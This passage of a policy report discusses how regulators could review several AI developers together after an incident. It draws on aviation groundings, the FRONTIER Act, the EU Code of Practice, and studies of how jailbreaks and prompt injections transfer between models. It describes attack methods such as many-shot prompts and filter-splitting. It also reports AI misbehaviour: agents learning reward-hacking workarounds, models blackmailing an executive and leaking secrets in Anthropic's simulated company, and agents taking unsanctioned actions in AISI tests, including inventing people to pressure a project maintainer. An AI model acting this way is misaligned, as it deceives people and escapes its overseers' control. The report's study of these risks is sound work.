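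Neither case crosses from one manufacturer to a competitor. The FAA can do that through directives on appliances, its category for equipment. If the equipment itself is unsafe, the directive can cover every aircraft that carries it, regardless of who built the aircraft. If the equipment is dangerous only because of how a manufacturer installed it, the FAA issues the directive against that aircraft instead. This aviation rule would have been the most useful in the Irregular case. A regulator could have issued an order against Irregular's test environment if the environment was at fault, or against a developer if it had connected the environment wrongly.

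### How the grounding ended

The grounding of the MD-11, designed by McDonnell Douglas (now owned by Boeing), lasted six months. In early May 2026, the FAA approved Boeing's plan to replace a bearing in the pylon and inspect the area more often, and FedEx resumed commercial flights on May 10 (Kulisch, in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*). UPS never flew its MD-11s again. By late June, FedEx had four back in service and expected to have the other 25 ready by the end of the year, while Western Global had reactivated two, according to FreightWaves' *More FedEx MD-11 cargo jets return to service, others are retired*.

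Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for both the FAA and the NTSB, told the Associated Press he was surprised it had taken so long, because investigators had quickly identified the likely problem (WTOP News, 2026). A regulator can ground a fleet before anyone knows the cause, but it needs a repair it trusts before it can lift the grounding.

It is harder to date when the restrictions ended for the DC-10 and MD-10, because the FAA's statement in May mentioned only the MD-11. Orbis International, a charity with an eye hospital inside an MD-10, had expected to fly again before its 2026 program began. In January it learned that the restrictions would last longer and started to rearrange its work, according to its *Statement on FAA Directive for MD-10 Aircraft* (2025). At least one aircraft of a model covered by the extension has flown since. *Retired KC-10 Extender Tanker Has Risen From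 Boneyard To Fly Again* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a former Air Force KC-10, a tanker based on the DC-10, left storage in Arizona for a private refueling company in October. Owners of a few old aircraft may wait longer for a fix than the owner of a big fleet, because the manufacturer has less reason to hurry.

### Ten earlier bearing failures

The inspections soon showed that the FAA had been right about the MD-11. UPS found fractures in the same bearing on three of its 26 aircraft, according to Aviation Week & Space Technology's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). The bearing sits inside two metal lugs that help attach the engine to the wing. When its outer ring broke, it could shift the load and crack the lugs, both of which failed on Flight 2976.

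The FAA could have acted years earlier if it had known what others knew. The NTSB found ten previous failures of the bearing, beginning in 2002. Boeing had reports of seven, and the FAA had reports of four, including two that Boeing also had. Neither had a report of the remaining failure.

In 2007 a mechanic found a broken bearing and a cracked lug on the same aircraft. Boeing's internal review board decided that this was "not a safety issue", reasoning that if one lug failed, the other would hold. An FAA adviser testified that the information about the cracked lug had not entered the formal reporting process, and that the determination might well have been different if it had.

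Boeing redesigned the bearing and told airlines about it in a 2008 service letter, which did not mention cracked lugs. A service letter is only advice, as Insurance Journal (2026) explains. UPS read the letter, and an updated one in 2011, and decided both times that it did not need to act. The letter did not prohibit airlines from replacing a broken bearing with another of the old design, according to the NTSB.

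McDonnell Douglas had taken the problem more seriously. In 1980 it issued a bulletin describing failures of the bearing's ring as a "safety of flight condition", Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer. The MD-11 did not exist yet, so the bulletin must have concerned the DC-10. In 2025 the FAA extended the grounding from the MD-11 to the DC-10 because the two aircraft were similar. For the same reason, the 1980 warning could have been applied to the MD-11 decades earlier.

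The decision is difficult partly because the FAA receives so many reports. Boeing sends it about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half describe potential safety issues, and only 50 to 100 lead to directives. With so many reports, much depends on how the manufacturer classifies each one. Boeing has lost its analysis of the 2002 failure, and its head of fleet operations could not explain to the NTSB why his predecessors had reported some later failures but not others.

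The FAA relied on Boeing's analysis again in 2014, when it agreed to the company's request to postpone the first advanced inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made only 6,058 flights. The UPS aircraft had made about 21,000 flights when it crashed, so the inspection would already have been due under the original limit.

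## What would two AI developers have to share to be reviewed together?

The FAA can extend a finding from one aircraft to a fleet because manufacturers must build every aircraft of a type to the same approved design. AI regulators have no comparable assurance, because developers keep their architectures, training data and training methods secret and change them often. The word "model" is also imprecise, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model with different safeguards. A fault from training would probably affect both, but a fault in a classifier that only Fable 5 had would not affect Mythos 5.

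Two developers can share a fault even if they are otherwise different. When the A320 fleet needed new software, regulators selected aircraft only by their flight computer and software version. An AI regulator could similarly start from the apparent cause of the incident and look for other developers that share it. The shared factor could be a common ancestor of their models, an architecture, a training method, a safeguard design, a supplier or a way of running the company.

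### Derivation from a common model

If developer B made its model by modifying developer A's weights, the regulator has about the best evidence of a shared fault it could get. B's model started as an exact copy of A's and probably kept any weakness that B did not deliberately train out. The modifications may also have removed some of A's safeguards. A regulator with both sets of weights can check this link by comparing them directly. If A published its weights for anyone to use, B may acknowledge the source.

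Training a new model on A's answers leaves fewer traces. A's account records may show a customer asking millions of questions, but the customer can spread them over many accounts, and B's model contains none of A's weights.

It is also less clear what such a model inherits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning". The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of these sequences, which contained only numbers. With the Chinese model Qwen, a student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary sequences. The effect was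 weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. A statistical test on one set of sequences could barely distinguish them from ordinary ones, so a regulator that inspected B's training data might see nothing wrong.

These experiments are weak evidence about a developer that trains its own model on a rival's answers, because each student began as a copy of the model its teacher was built on. A fondness for a politician is also different from a security flaw. Still, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire related traits along with the teacher's own, and that tests for only the original trait can miss them. A regulator that tested B's model only for the exact misbehavior seen in A's could wrongly clear it.

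If an incident happened at developer A, a review of every developer that trained on answers from A's models would probably be too broad. The internet contains so much chatbot text that most developers have presumably trained on some of A's by accident. A review limited to models derived from A's could miss others with the same flaw. For example, if A and developer B both built on the same published model, and the flaw came from that model, the review would miss both B and the original.

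### The derived-model clauses in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency, has the same gap. Under Section 8(d)(3), an order covers the model it names and that model's descendants, but not its ancestors or siblings.

The clause on modified models covers any model made by changing the named model's weights. Its examples are fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely), pruning (removing some of them) and merging with another model. The clause on derived models covers any model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations, but only if it was developed after the developer received the order. The Secretary can narrow either clause in an individual order.

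Suppose the Secretary suspends A's model on September 1, and the order leaves both clauses as they are.

| What happens | Does the order extend to the new model? | Must its developer obey? |
|---|---|---|
| **A fine-tunes the model in August** | Yes | Yes |
| **A trains a smaller model on its answers in August** | No, unless the Secretary names the smaller model too | Not for this model |
| **A trains a smaller model on its answers in October** | Yes | Yes |
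| **B, acting alone, fine-tunes A's published weights** | Yes | Apparently not |
| **B, acting alone, trains a model on A's answers in October** | Yes | Apparently not |

The last two rows follow from a separate clause on who must comply. An order binds A, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns. It binds an outsider only if the outsider knows about the order and acts in concert with one of these parties. The civil penalty, up to $10 million per violation, applies only to those the order binds. The model clauses therefore seem meant to stop A from relaunching a suspended model under a new name. They should do that fairly well, but they would not bring independent developers into a review.

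The September 1 cutoff is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a flaw can pass to a smaller model in August as easily as in October. The phrase "substantial part" will also cause arguments. If A's answers make up 2% of B's training data but nearly all of its material on computer security, a lawyer could plausibly argue either side.

The Secretary could instead issue a separate order against B, with its own finding of danger. But the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count includes the original training run and later modifications, so a fine-tuned copy of a very large model would probably exceed that threshold, but a small model that B trains from scratch on A's answers might not.

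The wording may change. Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, but the full text had not appeared ten days later. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to do much of the work of building new models (recursive self-improvement). Depending on the details, those disclosures could help a regulator trace how one model contributed to another.

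### Architecture and training methods

A useful architectural class has to be defined by features more specific than the transformer itself. Any customer can observe a few of these, such as a model's maximum prompt length and whether it accepts images. The regulator would have to ask the developer about the rest.

Suppose a user gets past A's safeguards by filling a very long prompt with hundreds of invented conversations in which an assistant complies with dangerous requests. A model that can't read such a long prompt is safe from this attack, so the regulator can leave its developer out of the review. The remaining group would probably still be too large, because some developers will have trained their models to resist the attack. Similar architecture is therefore only weak evidence that an attack on one model will work on another.

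A shared training method is more likely to spread bad habits, such as the workarounds that OpenAI's agents learned. An outsider would see only the behavior, so the regulator would need the developer's records of what it rewarded during training.

A review might cover every developer whose scoring program checked an agent's final answer but not how the agent got it. Covering everyone who uses reinforcement learning would be far too broad here. Even the narrower class could miss a developer with the same problem. If developer C pays people to grade its agents' work, and the graders don't notice when an agent has copied the answer, C's agents can learn to cheat too.

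### Safeguards and suppliers

After a jailbreak, the regulator would naturally look at safeguard design. It can try the jailbreak on other public models and ask their developers how their protections work. Suppose A's filter reads each answer separately, and a user gets a dangerous program past it in twenty harmless-looking pieces. Any filter that reads one answer at a time may have the same weakness.

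A class of "all developers with output filters" would wrongly include B, whose filter reads the whole conversation, and wrongly exclude a developer with no filter, whose model might output the program without any trick. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could define a restriction by the "presence or absence" of specified safeguards. Each order would still concern one developer's models, but the same wording would suit a class, such as every model without a filter that reads the whole conversation.

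A common supplier is the easiest ground to prove, because contracts and invoices document it. A supplier can also spread almost any defect in what it provides, from a bad dataset to a test environment with an open internet connection, as with Irregular. But a firm that sells test environments may also sell training courses, and a developer that bought only a course does not belong in the class. Open-source software causes the opposite problem, because a customer list would miss its users. Anyone can download it without giving a name, and a developer may be running it inside a larger package without realizing it.

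### Organizational practice

Some faults come from how people work. OpenAI's on-call staff let a flagged evaluation continue, and staff at another company might do the same if they had similar instructions and similar pressure to finish. To find out, a regulator could read the company's procedures, check how its staff handled earlier alerts and interview the staff. This would take longer than looking up a supplier.

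Paperwork alone is a poor basis for deciding which developers to review together. FirstEnergy's work orders indicated that it had cleaned the reactor head at Davis-Besse, when it had not. If the NRC had limited a review to plants with no record of cleaning the head, it would have left out Davis-Besse, the only plant with a hole in its reactor head.

### The EU test for similar models

The European Union already has a written test for comparing AI models, although the test is meant to reduce developers' work. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a chapter of a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models. A developer that signs it can skip some steps, such as an outside evaluation, for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

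A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has the report.
- The developer has enough information about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

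The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there is no other reasonable ground to think it is greater.

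The developer applies the test separately to each risk, so two models can count as similar for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A regulator deciding which developers to review together should do the same. Two developers might be similar enough to review together after a jailbreak that helps hackers, but not after a leak of model weights.

Other parts of the test would transfer badly to a joint review. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but two models with identical scores can have completely different filters. A much weaker model can pass the test as "safer" even if it has the same filter as the reference model. The developer also needs good information about both models. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models and for any model whose full details, including its weights, are available to the developer. A competitor's secret model would rarely qualify, so each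 developer will mostly compare its own models. A regulator with access to several companies' records could make comparisons that the companies cannot.

A regulator would also have to reverse the way the test treats uncertainty. Under the Code, a developer that is unsure how similar two models are must leave a wide safety margin, which makes it harder to call them similar. This is sensible when similarity leads to an exemption. In a class-wide review, similarity leads only to questions, so a regulator that is unsure whether B uses A's filter should ask B. Before suspending a developer, the regulator should return to requiring a wide margin, because a mistake would do much more harm.

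The Code does have a small class-wide review. A serious incident could give a developer reasonable grounds to doubt a reference model. If that model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another reference for every model that depended on it, or to complete the work it skipped. If the developer compared five models with one faulty reference, all five must be reviewed again. But six months is far too long, because the developer may have replaced some of those models by then.

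### What developers would file in advance

A regulator would often have to define its first class of developers before it had a full explanation of the incident. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer must make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That report doesn't have to include a root cause analysis, which may come as late as 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

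The registration statement in the FRONTIER Act would not help the Commerce Department much in finding out what two developers have in common. It contains a large developer's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts.

The EU is closer to having a usable design record. Developers that sign the Code agree to keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and of how the model fits into larger systems. They must give these to the AI Office on request. The European Commission also provides a standard Model Documentation Form for the Code's separate transparency chapter. A license could require a similar short, standard form designed to help find shared faults.

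| What the developer files | What a regulator could find |
|---|---|
| **The models it modified or deliberately trained on** | Relatives of a faulty model, including ancestors and siblings |
| **General architecture, types of input and longest prompt** | Models open to an attack that needs one of these features |
| **Main training stages after pretraining, and who or what scores the results** | Developers that may have rewarded the same habit |
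| **Each safeguard, its maker and its version** | Models with the failed safeguard, and models with none |
| **Outside firms, datasets and software used in training, testing and deployment** | Other users of a faulty product |
| **Who can stop a test, and how long the developer keeps test records** | Companies with a similar chain of command, and companies able to search for similar incidents |

Each version of a model would need its own entry so that the record distinguishes Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The developer would also need to update the entry within days of a significant change, because an out-of-date record could lead a regulator to leave out of the review a company that had switched to the faulty product the week before.

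A regulator with complete records could have searched them for Irregular in late July 2026 and found Meta and Google in minutes. A records search would have helped less after the Amazon jailbreak in June. It could have identified models with comparable classifiers, or with none, but someone would still have had to try the jailbreak on them.

### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers could reasonably object that such a registry would expose their trade secrets. Competitors would learn the most from a developer's training recipe, meaning which data it uses, in what proportions, and exactly how it scores the results. A regulator rarely needs this in the first few days, so the filing can leave it out. The name of a testing firm is usually much less sensitive, and a regulator would have needed it in July.

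The FRONTIER Act has some protections worth copying. It would limit access to incident reports to officials with a specific need to know, and let large developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site. It would also exempt the outside assessors' reports from public records requests, but only material from those assessments is covered, so a design record would need a separate exemption.

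Attackers are a harder problem, because the entries on safeguards and suppliers would be the most useful ones to them too. An intruder who has a way past one vendor's filter could use the registry to find the vendor's other customers and target them. This may not help much with public chatbots, since the intruder can simply try the same trick on all of them. It would help more with internal test environments, which outsiders can't easily probe. The regulator could reduce the danger, though not eliminate it, by keeping descriptions of known weaknesses out of the registry and preventing anyone from downloading the whole thing.

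A regulator could do without a central registry, because there are few frontier developers and it could ask all of them in one afternoon whether they use a certain product. They could answer quickly only if they already had an accurate inventory, so the duty to keep the inventory matters more than the duty to file it. A license could require developers to maintain the full inventory themselves and hand over any part of it within 48 hours.

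Asking every developer about a product tells even those that don't use it where the weakness may be, which makes a leak more likely. It also relies on a prompt and honest answer from a company that may have something to hide. A reasonable compromise would be to file only the names of suppliers and parent models centrally and leave the rest with the developer. Supplier entries would be among the easiest to check, because the supplier usually has its own record of the sale.

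## Do AI models from different developers fail in the same ways?

Models from different developers often have the same kinds of failure, but some fail far more often than others. Even if design records show that developers A and B use similar methods, a regulator can't tell whether B's model will fail where A's did unless someone runs the same test on both. Researchers have done this with jailbreaks, misbehaving agents, bad training data and ordinary exam questions. Two models may share a failure because they were built from the same earlier model, were trained in similar ways or simply have similar ability, and each cause would give a regulator a different group of developers to review.

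### How far an attack carries over

The best-known early evidence comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had a program search for strings of text that would make small open models comply with forbidden requests. They then added the strings to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models that had played no part in the search. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4, 66% with Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% with Anthropic's Claude 2. (PaLM 2 got eight chances to answer each prompt and the others got one, so its figure is too high for a fair comparison.)

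Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones differ just as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, whose names the organizers hid, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

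The same results can look much worse when counted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted more than 90% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in each of the 37 scored scenarios. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates near 100% across diverse models in an earlier competition. Before concluding from such a figure that every developer has the same problem, a regulator should check whether it counts single attempts or persistent attackers who eventually succeeded.

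The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten a well-protected model often worked on the others too. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

An incident at the best-protected developer is therefore stronger evidence about its peers than an incident at the worst-protected one. A regulator might assume the reverse, reasoning that a careful company was unlucky and a careless one is typical. In June 2026 Anthropic insisted that Fable 5 had exceptionally strong safeguards. If so, there was reason to try Amazon's jailbreak on rival models. The prompt injection competition is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, which are a different kind of attack.

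These results come from only forty-four attacks, and participants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to carry over more than they do. Most of the models also had their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had beaten, so one failed attempt doesn't establish that B's model is safe.

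*APort Vault* (2026) found that attacks carried over between models much less often. This benchmark tests whether an attacker can get an AI agent to make a payment it isn't permitted to make. The researchers replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models at three of the benchmark's levels. Only 83 attacks produced a forbidden payment on any model. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one model, and none worked on more than five. Attacks that only got a model to request a payment carried over far more readily. The researchers conclude that a business could probably escape a known attack by switching models, but would gain no general protection.

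At another level of the same benchmark, the prompt told the models to comply, and 13 attacks worked on 13 of the 14 models. The paper attributes this to the instruction, not to the quality of the attacks. A regulator that tested B and C with a badly written prompt could likewise mistake the prompt's effect for an industry-wide flaw.

### Four flagship models and the same jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, reported the largest recent differences between developers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested one flagship model from each of four companies in July 2026. They built jailbreaks by combining mostly public techniques, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and another 500 with expert guidance. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if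 it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5 (xAI)** | 63 | 385 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google)** | 18 | 231 |
| **Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic)** | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI)** | 0 | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using its random method would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, it estimates a cost of at least $14,000, and a universal jailbreak may not exist.

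The zeros apply only to common, fixed attacks. The researchers left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses and can be more powerful. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards a month earlier, and Anthropic had since added a new classifier.

Grok and Gemini seem to share a vulnerability, but this may be because both lack certain protections. Timm and colleagues argue that the developers with weak protections could fix these vulnerabilities with publicly described methods that other companies already use, such as separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. If that is right, a review should cover every developer without such protections, even if its models have nothing else in common with Grok or Gemini.

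A company's safeguards can also be strong in one field and weak in another. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. Reviewers responding to a biological incident would therefore have little reason to treat xAI as they would after a cyberattack.

Models that share a failure can also diverge within months. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, including radicalization, when asked to. Many leading models did. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results, and newer versions of all three companies' models then made far fewer attempts, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. But according to the title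 of FAR.AI's February 2026 follow-up, listed in *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had worsened. A regulator would have grouped all three companies together based on the first result but treated Google as a special case based on the second.

### Models with a common ancestor

Common ancestry is the explanation for shared weaknesses with the best experimental support. It may explain part of the 2023 result. Vicuna, one of the open models Zou and colleagues used in their search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and they suggest this is why their strings worked so well on GPT models. Common ancestry does not obviously explain the result for PaLM 2, which Google made.

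Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 33 known kinds of jailbreak, each with 313 harmful requests, on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They sampled ten answers to each prompt because a model that refuses once may comply the next time.

They also needed a measure of how alike two models are. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they looked at a model's internal activity and listed the 100 other prompts that it represented most similarly. They then compared the lists from two models:

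Similarity = entries on both models' lists ÷ entries on either model's list

If the two lists for every prompt shared 50 entries, the score would be 50/150, or one third. In every high-scoring pair, jailbreaks that were strong against one model tended to work on the other. Some low-scoring pairs also shared jailbreaks, so a regulator could treat high similarity as a reason to question B but could not clear B because similarity was low.

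A third factor could cause both similarity and shared jailbreaks, so the researchers made models more alike. They trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers to 52,000 requests, all of them harmless. Afterward, jailbreaks that worked on the Qwen model were more likely to work on the Llama model too. The researchers had similar results with two other pairs of models from different families.

This is good evidence that training on a competitor's answers can create a shared weakness even if the answers are harmless. The implications for the most likely regulatory case are less clear. If A is the teacher and has the incident, the regulator needs to know whether A's problem will also appear in B, the student, but the experiment measured whether attacks developed on the student also worked on the teacher. The models were also fairly small, and the test did not include the separate filters that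 protect commercial products.

Subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes traits to a student model through unrelated data, seems to depend even more on shared ancestry, since it occurs mainly when both have the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that earlier researchers produced it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models as well as with open models.

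The paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a way of modifying a model that uses little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If so, a regulator would have to ask how a developer modified its model as well as which model it started from. Outsiders can't always find out how a model was modified. OpenAI does not disclose how its modification service works, so the researchers concentrated on open models.

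Models can also share an origin that isn't publicly known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that different models gave to the same exam questions. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. This would justify asking Google and Writer whether the models are related, though it doesn't prove that one came from the other.

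### Bad training data and shared methods

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained only to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice about unrelated subjects. A developer could buy a bad dataset without realizing it, or accidentally reward a bad habit, as OpenAI did with its agents' workarounds.

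*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines the effect across several datasets and model families. The misbehavior was broad, but much worse on some questions than on others. The researchers tried different training schedules to see if a model could learn the narrow lesson equally well with less general damage, but found none that clearly worked. They also found that a model's internal activity before the bad training could predict how well or badly it would answer particular questions afterward.

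So the damage seems to depend on both the data and the model trained on it. If two developers bought the same bad dataset, both of their models might misbehave, but not necessarily on the same questions. Here too, testing B's model only for A's exact misbehavior could miss B's problems.

There is less direct evidence about training methods. In the Gray Swan competition, slightly different versions of one attack template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the cause is something most developers do, such as training models to follow instructions. This is plausible because the attack works by passing off the attacker's text as a legitimate instruction. But showing that a training method was responsible would require training the same model with and without it, which the researchers did not do. Participants may also have arrived at similar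 templates because they knew the same published tricks.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to protect itself or its goals. In the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, each model managed an email account at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model was told to serve American interests, then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that day with a model that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail appeared to be the only way to stop the replacement.

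In other versions, Anthropic removed one of the pressures. It also gave the models a chance to leak secret documents to a competitor. It ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows how often seven of the models misbehaved, as a percentage of each model's runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with only the threat | Leaking secrets, with only the conflicting goals |
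|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| **Grok 3 Beta** | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| **Claude Haiku 3.5** | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When neither pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents once. The behavior was therefore a response to the situation, and models from most of the developers responded the same way.

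But similar rates can have different causes. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 both blackmailed the executive in most runs of the main scenario. Without the conflicting goals, Opus 4's rate hardly changed, while GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing. A regulator that had seen only the main scenario's results might order both developers to make the same fix. If that fix dealt only with how models react to being replaced, it would probably do little for GPT-4.1, which leaked secrets in 99% of the runs where it faced no threat.

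A low rate of misbehavior on one test is also a poor reason to exempt a developer from review. Qwen3 rarely blackmailed anyone, but it leaked documents in three out of four runs.

Which company developed a model predicted little about how often it showed this behavior. Anthropic's models ranged from 10% to 96% in the main scenario, a wider range than the gap between its worst model and most of its competitors' models. Capability may partly explain the differences, since some of the lowest rates came from smaller or older models, but the test could not separate capability from training. Anthropic concluded that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent the behavior. That would be an industry-wide weakness, but no one can trace it to a particular method from this experiment.

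The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic knew of no real case when it published. It had also repeatedly adjusted them to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, misbehave. A scenario adjusted to provoke GPT-4.1 or Gemini might have produced a different ranking. In a separate run, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models would do the same.

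### Wrong answers in common

The most extensive evidence that models fail together comes from multiple-choice exams, but it is the least useful evidence for a safety review. Kim and colleagues analyzed the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set of questions, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

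Two models' mistakes were more alike if the models came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. On the first set of questions, coming from the same company raised the rate of agreement by about two percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation among the models) in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, although they compared only models from different developers. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often because both are right:

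Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right 49% of the time, and they would choose the same wrong answer about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so they would agree on 52% of questions by chance. If they agree on 76%, that is 24 points above chance out of a possible 48, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gave to every option. The researchers found that similarity rose with capability, but did not establish why. Their preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

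Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. Law students might well choose the same option, so the models' agreement on it doesn't necessarily mean they share a defect.

A wrong answer on an exam is a different kind of failure from a jailbreak. A model that gives a terrorist correct instructions for a weapon has made no mistake by an exam's standards. The failure was in its training to refuse, or in a filter that the exam never tested. The most capable models also differ in how easy they are to attack, though they should be about equally easy if shared exam errors were a good sign of shared safety flaws. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability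 and resistance to attack, and with 13 models it could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

Shared errors matter when developers or customers use one model to check another. For 98.4% of the questions on the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models got the right answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67% of the time. If B uses another company's AI model to watch its agents for misconduct, that model may not be an independent check. However,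 these experiments used exam answers and did not test whether monitors miss the same misconduct.

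## How would a regulator prove that a vulnerability is shared?

A regulator can question developer B on suspicion alone. To order repairs at B or suspend its model, it needs evidence about B's own systems that can survive a challenge from B's lawyers. It could collect that evidence in six steps:

1. State the suspected mechanism in a form that a test could disprove.
2. Reproduce the failure on the incident developer's model.
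3. Run the same test on the peer developers' models.
4. Search the peers' records for earlier cases that nobody noticed.
5. Require sworn answers to questions that tests and records leave open.
6. Have an independent body compare the causes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took several of these steps in 2026 after an incident in its own tests.

### An incident in 122 runs

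In July, AISI had AI agents try to break into a practice network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

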